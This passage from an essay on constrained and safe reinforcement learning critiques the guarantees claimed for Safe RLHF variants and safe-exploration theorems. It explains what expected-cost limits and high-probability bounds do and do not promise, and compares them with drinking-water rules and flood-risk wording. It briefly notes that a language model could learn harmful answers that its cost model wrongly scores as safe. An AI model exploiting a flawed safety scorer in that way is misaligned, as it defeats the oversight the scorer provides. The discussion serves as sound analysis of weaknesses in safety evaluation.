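Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this problem, in which λ can grow without bound, is equivalent to limiting the cost of every answer to the prompts in the dataset. Actual training caps λ, estimates the costs from samples and stops after a finite number of updates, so the trained model can still give some unsafe answers. In the Llama test, 8.54% of answers were over the limit. When the average rectified cost is above zero, it doesn't show whether many answers are slightly over the limit or a few are far over it.

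The table is weaker evidence for rectification than it first appears. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama3.2-3B had almost the same average cost and almost the same share of answers within the limit. RePO's advantage may therefore come partly from lowering costs in general, which a stricter limit on average cost might also achieve. Another experiment by Peng and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

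In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but the cost model classified 97% of its answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Their method compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's by ranking the costs of each and comparing them level by level. The designer can give the highest costs more weight, and this version did so with CVaR weights.

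Across the seven choices of weights, the share of safe answers ranged from 88% to 97%, and two did worse than Safe RLHF. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's answer in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. The method also does not limit how harmful any one answer can be. It only requires an improvement on a reference model that gave unsafe answers to 45% of the prompts.

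### Errors in the cost model

All these limits apply to scores from a neural network called the cost model. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for the main test, so the language model could learn to give harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. GPT-4 also rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the improvement was not just an artefact of the cost model. But under both methods, GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did.

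Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words even when the answer is harmless. One answer refused to help obtain confidential information and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The cost model scored this refusal as unsafe.

They trace another fault to how the model learns. Five answers to a prompt yield five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons. If all five answers are safe, the comparisons still teach the model to give some of them higher costs than others, which can push a safe answer's cost above zero. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on safety labels alone, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

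Pandit and colleagues also penalise only costs above a limit, but they take the average *before* applying the cut-off, whereas Peng and colleagues take it afterwards. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the two calculations give

max(average of −10 and 5, 0) = 0

average of max(−10, 0) and max(5, 0) = 2.5.

So the method of Pandit and colleagues would apply no penalty in this example. Their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, which prevents one very safe answer from offsetting many unsafe ones. They state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle because it would depend on the worst violation. The word "certifiable" in the paper's title could easily lead readers to expect a stronger guarantee.

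Errors in the cost model can also affect some users more than others. If the cost model often rates harmful answers in one dialect as safe, speakers of that dialect get little protection even when every score is within the limit.

### A separate limit for each example

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) argue that average limits can create disparities between inputs or users. They instead give every training example its own limit and multiplier. The Lagrangian method's single λ applies the same pressure to easy and difficult examples. With separate multipliers, the pressure grows on examples that repeatedly exceed their limits.

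In the safety experiment, the model had to refuse each unsafe prompt with at least a set probability and each safe prompt with at most a set probability. For the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.09 with a separate limit for each prompt. A learned cost model classified 96% of the answers as harmless with separate limits, compared with 53% and 78% for two versions of the average limit, though the 78% figure varied by about 30 percentage points between runs.

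Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit in a search-ranking task, but the largest violations persisted. In another task, a model had to decide whether to use a software tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it could not answer. An average limit improved its performance on unanswerable requests but worsened it on requests that needed a follow-up question. Separate limits improved performance on both kinds of request.

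Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that are impossible to meet. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tested a version that lets each example exceed its limit by its own amount, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. This version changed the original model less, but the cost model classified only 60% to 77% of its answers as harmless.

Even the strict version sets limits only for training examples. Hounie and colleagues observed that the improvement carried over to test examples, but they did not derive a bound on how well limits learned from a finite sample hold for new prompts. A limit on each example also does not cap the total risk to one person, which accumulates over many answers. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks ten questions a day has a 97% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer within a year.

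### The drinking-water rule

Regulators in the United States have replaced a system-wide average with separate limits in another field, drinking water. Utilities disinfect the water with chlorine and other chemicals, which also react with organic matter to form by-products. Studies have associated these by-products with bladder cancer but have not established that they cause it. By-product levels vary within a network, partly because water takes longer to reach some customers.

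In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the annual average of disinfection by-products in drinking water across all samples from a utility's network. In 1998 it set limits of 0.080 milligrams per litre for trihalomethanes and 0.060 for five haloacetic acids, again as averages over the network. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006) kept both limits but applied them to the annual average "at each monitoring location", as quoted in EPA's *Stage 2 DBPR Implementation Guidance* (2015).

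Suppose that four locations have annual averages of 40, 50, 60 and 150 micrograms of trihalomethanes per litre. Their mean is 75, so the network would have met the old limit of 80 micrograms (0.080 milligrams). It would fail the new rule because the fourth location has nearly twice the permitted level.

National survey data showed the same problem in real networks. Some locations regularly exceeded the limits in networks that complied on average, and some customers received water with by-product levels up to 75% above the limit. EPA wanted "more equitable" protection for customers and lower peaks, since some studies linked short exposures to possible effects on pregnancy.

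The new rule still averages over time. If a single location had readings of 40, 50, 60 and 150 in the four quarters of a year, its average would again be 75 and it would comply. EPA acknowledges that individual samples can exceed the limit, and it requires utilities to review their operations when levels become too high. A limit for a location also doesn't fully control individual exposure, because some people drink much more tap water than others.

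The protection that a limit for each location provides also depends on where the utility takes its samples. In more than half of the survey samples, the highest levels occurred somewhere other than where water had spent the longest time in the pipes. EPA therefore required utilities to look for the locations with the highest levels before choosing their monitoring sites. Similarly, a developer who tests an agent on a few convenient groups of users can miss the worst-affected group.

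### Whether each person is owed a limit

The argument for individual limits is that safety for some people does not make up for harm to another. The building manager in the first section could weigh one scuffed skirting board against many clean trips because any damage fell on her. A hillside resident whom a robot knocks down gains nothing from thousands of harmless trips in the centre. An average budget still lets other people's safety offset her injury, although she never agreed to this. If that is unfair, each person should have a limit on their own risk that no benefit to others can override.

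Such a limit can increase total harm. Suppose a town of 1,000 people must choose between two robot systems. System A gives 990 people an annual injury risk of 0.1% and the other ten a risk of 1%, so it causes 1.09 expected injuries a year. System B gives everyone a risk of 0.2%, so it causes 2. An individual limit of 0.5% rules out A, so 990 people face twice the risk to protect ten. That is hard to justify when the ten would face a risk of only 1%. If their risk under A were 10%, however, A would cause 1.99 expected injuries a year, only 0.01 fewer than B, and few people would impose such a risk on ten neighbours for that reduction.

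US drinking-water law addresses this kind of conflict. Reducing disinfection to protect customers at one location from by-products could expose the whole network to microbes. The law allows EPA to depart from the strictest feasible limit if meeting it would increase other health risks, but EPA must then minimise the overall risk. For this reason, EPA issued its by-products rule together with a rule on microbes.

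Limits for small groups are also hard to verify. In a test of 10,000 trips, a group that takes 0.1% of trips appears about ten times. Even if one in ten of the group's trips causes a collision, there is a 35% chance that the test includes none of those collisions. A developer can run extra tests for groups it has identified, but it cannot test the prompts that one person will write next year. This weakens any claim to have met an individual limit, but the average still cannot replace that limit.

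A designer can combine the two kinds of limit. EPA's advisory committee recommended a transitional phase with looser limits at each location, such as 0.120 milligrams per litre for trihalomethanes, alongside the stricter average over the network. EPA dropped this phase from the final rule, but the same structure would suit the invented delivery robot. If its designer keeps the overall budget of 0.01 collisions per trip and adds a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip in each district, the robot can take the fast route on only a tenth of its hillside trips. It uses the rest of the budget in the centre, and the gain in average reward falls from 0.2 to 0.038 per trip. The district limit changes who has the collisions, but the expected number remains 0.01 per trip.

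## What "with high probability" and "in every episode" mean in published guarantees

Many papers prove that their algorithm stays within its limit, often with a theorem of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every episode", where δ is a small number such as 0.05. In many of these theorems, the constraint is a limit on *expected* cost, and the probability concerns the learning process. Such a theorem does not guarantee that, apart from a 5% chance of failure, no episode will exceed the budget.

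### Two sources of chance

An agent that learns from experience keeps changing its policy. Write πₖ for the policy it uses in episode k. Chance affects the result in two places. Luck in the earlier episodes determines which data the agent has, and so which policy it chooses next. Once it has chosen, chance also determines how the episode goes and what it costs. The usual theorem treats the two differently:

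P(E[C | πₖ] ≤ d for every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ.

The expectation averages over everything that could happen in an episode under πₖ, and the probability is over the data. Suppose 100 laboratories each ran the algorithm from scratch with δ = 0.05. On average, at least 95 would, in every episode, use a policy whose expected cost is within the budget. In the other runs, the theorem puts no limit on how far a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget.

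The courier robot from the earlier sections has a budget of 25 and takes the fast route, at a cost of 100, on a quarter of its trips. If it uses this policy for 10,000 trips, the constraint holds "in every episode", yet about 2,500 trips cost four times the budget. Lowering δ to one in a million would make it less likely that the algorithm has misjudged the average, but those 2,500 trips would still happen. A theorem about the trips themselves would have to limit Cₖ, the actual cost of episode k:

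P(Cₖ ≤ d for every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the courier robot, this probability is already down to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, after ten trips.

The words "in every episode" mean that the policy used in each episode meets the expected-cost budget. Many methods meet this budget only at the end of training, if at all. Others allow a policy with an expected cost of 45 in one episode if a policy with an expected cost of 5 makes up for it in the next. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can alternate between two such policies and still have a total violation of zero. Theorems that hold in every episode rule this out, and a single probability δ covers the whole training run.

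### "Zero violation" and "hard constraints"

Liu, Zhou and colleagues published an influential theorem of this kind in 2021, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Their agent starts with a policy known to be safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the budget, and uses it until it has collected enough data. It then adds a safety margin to all its cost estimates and picks the most promising policy that still meets the budget. Liu and colleagues call the result "zero constraint violation" and describe their aim as "absolute safety with high probability". Their formal definition is the first formula above, so it concerns expected cost.

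Yu and colleagues prove that a similar algorithm gives up less reward while it learns. They motivate the work with applications such as collision avoidance, where a single violation can cause serious problems. But they define the violation in an episode as the policy's expected cost minus the budget, so a crash does not count as a violation if the policy's expected cost is within the budget.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves an "episode-wise" guarantee of zero violation for problems with too many states to list. It requires a *utility* to stay above a threshold, where other papers keep a cost below one. The threshold again applies to the expected total in each episode. To explain why it does not constrain each step, the paper gives the example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain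 its battery. That example calls for a limit on each flight. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, and the drone uses 50 units on nine flights out of ten but needs 150 on the tenth. Its expected use is 60 units, which is within the limit, but it runs out of power on one flight in ten.

The phrase "hard constraints" can mislead in the same way. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) object to methods that let a good episode cancel out a bad one, because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. But a limit on expected cost still lets good possible outcomes cancel out bad ones within a single episode. Their algorithm relies on this when it chooses at random, in each episode, between a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious one, with the odds set so that the expected cost stays within the limit.

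Under their formula for the first episode, an algorithm that meets this definition of "safe" may begin by acting at random. Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, the limit is 25 and the safe policy has an expected cost of 5. The algorithm then uses the safe policy with probability (1,000 − 25) / (1,000 − 5), or about 98%. Otherwise, in about one run in 50, it picks among all actions with equal probability. Even if acting at random cost the full 1,000, the expected cost would be about 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25, which is within the limit.

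The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws many possible models of how the robot moves and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the robot's true dynamics. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most d under those true dynamics. The 2δ covers two possible failures, each with probability δ: the agent's range of plausible dynamics may not contain the true ones, or none of the sampled models may be close to them. The paper lists its reliance on expected cost as a limitation and leaves constraints on individual states to future work.

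### Theorems about the episode itself

Some theorems bound the cost of each episode. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm finds the best policy under an anytime limit, which keeps the running total cost within the budget at every step with probability one. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states, actions and possible costs.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) has a weaker result of this type for an agent that learns from recorded data. For each episode drawn from the distribution that the method selects, the cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

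b + Σ γᵗ K / √Nₜ,

where b is the budget, γ is the discount factor and K is a constant that depends on δ. Nₜ is the number of times the data contain the action taken at step t in the same situation. With K = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the extra term is about 10 if every Nₜ is 100, and about 1 if every Nₜ is 10,000. The limit therefore applies to single episodes, but it is loose wherever the agent has little data.

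*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a limit on each episode than the other papers on expected cost. Its method, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it adds a cautious prediction of what the rest of the episode would cost if a conservative policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget, the conservative policy takes over at once.

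The prediction is still an average. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an episode has cost 15 so far, the budget is 25, and the predicted further cost is 9. The total is 24, so the agent may go ahead. But if the 9 comes from a one-in-ten chance of a further cost of 90 and no further cost otherwise, the episode may end at 105.

| Paper | What stays within the limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Expected cost of the policy in every episode | At least 1 − δ |
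| Stradi and colleagues | Expected cost of the policy in every episode | At least 1 − 5δ |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Expected cost of the policy in every episode | At least 1 − 2δ |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected discounted cost of the policy in every episode | At least 1 − δ |
| *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* | Discounted cost of the episode itself, apart from an error term | At least 1 − δ |
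| McMahan and Zhu | Running total of the episode itself | 1 |

### High-confidence RLHF

For a language model, "high-confidence safety" sounds like a claim about each answer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extend Safe RLHF, which limits the average score that a learned cost model gives to answers. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts before training. It then trains a candidate model against a deliberately strict version of the limit, has the candidate answer the reserved prompts, and scores the answers with the cost model. From these n scores it computes

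upper bound = mean + t × (standard deviation) / √n,

where t depends on δ and comes from Student's t-test. If the upper bound is at most zero, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

Under the theorem, the probability of returning a model with an average cost above the limit is at most δ. This does not limit the share of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives a harmless answer with a score of −5 to 90% of prompts and a harmful one with a score of +20 to the other 10%. The mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about −2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5 / √4,000 = −2.35, so the model passes easily. Testing on 400,000 prompts would bring the bound closer to −2.5, but 10% of the answers would still be harmful.

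In the HC-RLHF paper's experiments, the cost model rated between 97% and 99% of the method's answers as safe. That is a good result, but the cost model still rated up to three answers in a hundred as harmful.

The probability δ also covers runs that return no model, which the theorem counts as safe. If 90 out of 100 runs end in "No Solution Found" and the other ten return unsafe models, the failure rate is 10%, as δ = 0.1 allows, even though every returned model is unsafe. So when a model passes the test, a developer cannot conclude from the theorem alone that its average is within the limit with 90% probability.

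### When the test shows no harm

A small test can make a policy that exceeds its budget appear to meet it, because the test may miss rare, high-cost episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10,000 with probability 0.001 in each episode and otherwise no cost. Its expected cost is 10, twice a budget of 5. The chance that a test of 100 episodes shows no cost at all is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the policy then appears to meet its budget. In the remaining 10% of tests, at least one episode has the high cost and the average is 100 or more, so no test of this size can give an average near the true value of 10.

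The tester couldn't detect the problem from the standard error either. If all 100 costs are zero, their standard deviation is also zero, so the t-test formula gives an upper bound of zero whatever the value of δ. A test using this formula would pass this policy nine times out of ten. The formula is reliable only if the sample mean roughly follows a normal distribution, which Chittepu and colleagues state as an assumption. This assumption is often reasonable for 4,000 scores from a cost model, but not for a rare and enormous cost.

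Another version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs have a known range. With costs between 0 and 10,000 and 95% confidence, that version would set the upper bound at about 1,200 after 100 cost-free episodes. The policy would correctly go uncertified, but so would a perfectly safe one.

If each episode independently has a probability p of a bad event, the chance of none in 100 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 3%. So a test of 100 episodes without a bad event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3%. For n episodes, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

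In the invented case, where every bad episode costs 10,000, a budget of 5 allows bad episodes at a rate of 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An operator would need about 6,000 episodes without a cost to support the claim that the policy meets this budget, and about three million trips without a catastrophe to support a catastrophe limit of one in a million per trip.

The rule applies only if the tester has not chosen the policy for its clean record. Suppose a developer tests ten policies for 100 episodes each, and each policy has a 1% chance of a collision per episode. Each has a 37% chance of finishing its test without a collision, so the chance that at least one does is about 99%. If the developer reports only a policy that passed, its clean test is almost no evidence of safety. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would avoid the problem, and this is one reason why HC-RLHF reserves prompts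 that it does not use in training.

Checking δ takes many training runs, because that probability is over the learning process. A thousand test episodes from one trained agent count as one run. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the whole HC-RLHF procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 and found no failures. By the exact version of the rule, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, which is just low enough to support their claim of 10%. The calculation treats the runs as independent, although each drew its training data by resampling. Wendl and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Even five runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the support for their guarantee has to come from the proof.

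Their charts generally show a policy's cost as an average over 128 episodes. The "largest" cost recorded during training is therefore probably the largest of these averages, and a single episode may have had a much higher cost.

### Discounted proofs and undiscounted results

A theorem may also bound a different quantity from the one reported in the results. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the expected *discounted* cost, in which later violations count for less, but they report the undiscounted cost in their experiments.

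Suppose two robots run in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first collides at each of the first 25 steps and then never again, for a discounted cost of 22.2. The second collides only in the second half, at every step, so it has 500 collisions but a discounted cost of just 0.65. If the limit on discounted cost is 1, only the second robot meets it.

Discounting is appropriate if the task might end at any moment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum gives the expected total cost of a trip that has a 1% chance of ending after each step, and so lasts 100 steps on average. Late collisions count for less because most trips end before then. If every trip lasts 1,000 steps, the discounted sum no longer gives the expected total cost.

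When costs cannot be negative, the discounted cost is never higher than the undiscounted cost, so a limit on the undiscounted cost also covers the discounted cost. How tightly a limit on the discounted cost restricts the undiscounted cost depends heavily on the discount factor. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted cost can be at most 2.7 times the discounted cost with a factor of 0.999, but about 23,000 times with a factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.99, a discounted budget of 25 allows a cost of 1 at each of the last 862 steps.

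Leaving costs undiscounted avoids the gap between discounted and total cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Liu and colleagues both prove their results for the plain sum of costs over a fixed-length episode. Tomashevskiy discounts the reward but not the cost, so late violations count in full toward the budget.

### What a proof takes for granted

The theorems on learning deal thoroughly with an agent that does not know its environment and must estimate it from limited data, but they assume that the agent has a safe policy to start from. Liu, Yu, Kitamura and Stradi and their colleagues all require a known policy whose expected cost is below the budget. Stradi and colleagues consider this realistic because there is often a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. This is true of a parked delivery robot but not of a drone in mid-air. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement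 Learning* requires prior knowledge of the dynamics good enough to certify at least one policy, and states that no policy can count as safe without such knowledge.

Another assumption is that future situations resemble those the agent learned from. The proof for HC-RLHF requires the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to escape detection, which would weaken the guarantee. In the title of Stradi and colleagues' paper, "adversarial" refers only to the losses, which measure task performance and may change arbitrarily, while the safety costs must follow a fixed distribution.

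No theorem guarantees that the cost signal measures the harm. In a test of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with a tyre. This is a sensible measure for that track, but a car that brushed against a child at low speed would lose little energy. The proof for HC-RLHF likewise takes the cost model's scores as the definition of harm, so if the scores are wrong, the theorem can still hold when the answers are harmful. A test that uses the same signal will miss the same errors, so someone has to inspect the episodes or measure the harm in another way to find them.

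Finally, a guarantee holds only for the policy that the proof or test covers. SOOPER's guarantee applies to the learned policy together with the conservative policy that can take over from it. During training, the learned policy may try unsafe behaviour in simulation because the takeover protects the real robot. However, the algorithm's final output is the learned policy, and an operator who deploys it without the takeover rule loses the guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends its theorem to the policy it returns at the end, so the operator can use that policy alone.

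The tested software may differ from the algorithm in the proof. The proof for *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, and may use a very large number of sampled models. The race car experiment used a small collection of neural networks instead, so the theorem does not apply to it. The car stayed within its limit in all three training runs, but three runs without a failure are compatible with failure in up to 63% of runs.

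## How people read averages, limits and probabilities

A statement about expected cost can be correct and still leave readers with a false belief about single episodes. It is unclear how often this happens, because studies of how users, engineers or regulators read cost budgets in reinforcement learning are hard to find. The user studies in *xSRL* (2024) come fairly close. The researchers recruited 270 people, some of them university students, explained an agent's safety constraints to them in everyday language and showed them how the agent behaved in risky situations. But they were studying whether people trusted the explanations, not what people thought a cost budget guaranteed.

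The rest of the evidence comes by analogy from rain forecasts, flood warnings and bank risk limits. In each field, experts publish a number with an exact statistical meaning, and people outside the field act on it.

Readers can form a false belief about a result because they misunderstand a correct statement or because the writer claims more than the measure supports. Even when both are careful, someone may leave out a qualification when summarizing the paper or when using the summary to make a decision. Teaching readers statistics would help them understand correct statements, but it would not restore a missing qualification.

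### Budgets, limits and bounds

In ordinary English, a limit applies all the time. A driver who passes a school at 90 kilometres per hour has broken a speed limit of 50, even if she averaged 45 over the trip. "Constraint satisfied" and "safe policy" sound just as strict. "Budget" is looser, because a household that overspends in December can make up for it in January. An expected-cost budget allows something close to this. But "budget" can also mean all the money available, which nobody can overspend even once.

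Researchers routinely use words like "compliance" and "violation" for averages. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for screening an agent's actions, which a caption describes as "maintaining budget compliance in most cases, with violations mostly limited to near-zero budgets". The graph plots average episode cost, so a violation here is an average above the budget. A careful reader can work this out because the caption correctly names the quantity, but a newcomer would probably take a violation to be an episode that went over budget. The main text is less cautious than the caption, since it omits "mostly" and describes violations as occurring "only at near-zero budgets".

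The shaded bands in the same graph show the standard error of the mean over 100 test tasks, but they are easy to misread as showing how much the cost varies between tasks. If the budget were 1 and a policy had a cost of 5 on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the others, the band would run from 0.35 to 0.65, well below the budget.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses stronger wording. It credits its method with "providing a much tighter safety bound" than a rival on a task where the method's cost was 57.20 ± 30.02, 76% below that of an agent trained without constraints. In mathematics, a bound is a number that a quantity cannot pass, but 57.20 is an average, and single episodes can exceed it. On another task, the paper calls a 76% reduction in cost a "76% safety improvement", but an agent could achieve that reduction by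 avoiding minor bumps while having serious collisions as often as before. The tables label these figures as costs, so the results themselves are not in doubt, but the wording claims more than they support.

The word "guarantee" is sometimes justified. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem headed "Safety Guarantees" that bounds both the expected cost and the probability that an episode breaks the constraint. One condition of the theorem is that the largest error in predicting the cost of a step, multiplied by the number of steps, stays below a safety margin δ. With 1,000 steps and a margin of 5, each prediction must be accurate to within 0.005. This δ differs from the one in the previous section's theorems, where δ is the probability of failure. A larger δ makes violations rarer here but means a weaker guarantee there.

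### Thirty per cent of what?

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the 103 New Yorkers chose the answer about days, which is what meteorologists mean, but only between a fifth and a third of respondents did so in each European city. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

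When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, most participants correctly turned 30% into "3 in 10" or odds of 7 to 3 against rain. But they misunderstood what the 30% was a percentage of. Across all cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the intended meaning, with a correlation of 0.2. People in Amsterdam did much worse than New Yorkers, even though Dutch forecasts had included these probabilities since 1975.

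Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

People commonly misread a rain forecast by taking a chance of rain to mean that some rain is certain. A reader of a safety report could easily make the same mistake with an average, taking an expected cost of 10 to mean a small cost in every episode, even if it comes from a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes the psychologist Susan Joslyn on a related problem, that a forecast high of 53 degrees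 makes forecasters seem sure of it when it is the middle of a range of perhaps 49 to 56. A mean cost reported as a single number gives the same impression of certainty.

How many people misunderstand depends partly on how researchers ask. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, and only 3% chose the answer about time and 3% the one about area. But the other two answers were longer and more carefully worded, and over half of the residents chose the wrong one of those two, that rain would fall *somewhere* in the forecast area. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports that Joslyn, who studied 450 college students, estimated that about half of people know the intended meaning.

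A misreading may also have little effect on what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast gave an average of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 50.6% for those who thought it referred to area. A misunderstanding that barely changes behaviour is harmless, but misreading is more worrying when the number describes a danger and the reader has to decide whether to insure against it.

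### The 100-year flood

A "100-year flood" is a flood whose size has a 1% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any year. In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel says that someone protected against a 100-year flood has a reliability of only 36% over the next century.

Many people take a name like "100-year flood" to mean that such floods come on a schedule. Claims Journal's *Use of ‘100 Year’ and ‘500 Year’ Flood Terms Misleads Insureds* (2008) reports that some residents dropped their flood insurance after the great Midwestern floods of 1993 because they expected never to see such a disaster again. By 2008 the region had flooded again. Polatel (2026), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, has repeatedly heard people in Florida conclude after a "1-in-500-year" storm that they are "good for another 499 years". She considers engineers'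 way of describing flood risk statistically sound but badly suited to the public.

Anecdotes like these cannot separate the effect of the wording from ordinary optimism. Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2017) tested that effect experimentally in *Expressing flood likelihood*. They showed 243 college students the flood levels of an imaginary creek, according to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. One group saw the levels labelled with return periods, such as "10-year", another with the chance per year, such as "10%", and another with only the letters A, B and C. Half of each group learned that a flood had reached a given level last year, and the other half that the last such flood was ten years ago. The students then judged how likely another one was.

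Students who saw return periods rated a flood as more likely if the last one was ten years ago, as if the next one were due. Those who saw only letters expected more flooding after a recent flood. The date of the last flood had the least effect on students who saw a percentage. A second experiment with 803 people recruited online gave the same pattern.

Since "10-year" and "10%" describe the same risk, the difference between those two groups must come from the wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the surveys that wording alone can create a false belief. Even the group given percentages tended to overestimate the chance of a flood, though, so the better wording did not produce an accurate belief. A cost budget could have a similar effect. An operator who reads that a robot averages one collision per 100 trips may relax after a collision, although if trips are independent,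 the chance of a collision on the next trip is unchanged.

People also don't always act on the description they understand best. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, surveyed residents of a flood-prone community about four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. They found a gap between how well people understood a description and how much it persuaded them, and possible problems with the 26% version. Grounds and colleagues had more encouraging results, since participants who saw percentages were not much less concerned than the others. In PBS Wisconsin's *The 100-year flood concept is showing its age*, Julie Kiang, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, calls the term "100-year flood" "a number that a person can relate to", although she also sees its drawbacks.

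### How a probability becomes a yes or no

Some people never receive a probability because someone else has already converted it into a yes-or-no forecast. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when meteorologists there supply a percentage, journalists change it to "it will rain" or "it will not rain". Even a listener in Milan who understands probability perfectly could therefore hear a certainty.

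Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands “protected” by 100-year levees*, studied a case where an official classification affected where people lived. Under the US flood insurance programme, land behind a levee certified against the 100-year flood is officially outside the floodplain. A larger flood can still overtop the levee, and the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. An earthquake could also break the levee without an exceptional flood. But the official map shows only whether a house is in the floodplain, and an owner outside it need not buy flood insurance.

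Ludy and Kondolf sent questionnaires to households in a new development in Stockton, California, on land near or below sea level. Of the 114 households that replied, 59% rated their flood risk as low and 6% thought they had none. Only three respondents correctly defined "100-year flood". Another 31% said they understood the term but defined it wrongly, and a common answer was that it is a major flood that comes every 100 years, "a worst-case scenario". Calling it a worst case confuses a statistical threshold with a maximum. Education gave little protection against this mistake, since about three quarters of the respondents had at least a four-year degree.

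But just over half of the respondents did not know the term at all, so their sense of safety must have come from something other than misinterpreting it. Two respondents had asked their estate agents whether the houses were in a floodplain, and the agents told them no. Ludy and Kondolf note that this was officially correct. The engineers had calculated a probability, the insurance programme had used it to draw a boundary on a map, and the agents had read the map accurately. But the answer they gave the buyers left out the remaining risk.

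Only 23% of the households surveyed replied, and Ludy and Kondolf did not check whether they differed from those that didn't. Some residents may simply have trusted the government not to allow building in a dangerous place, regardless of what the place was called.

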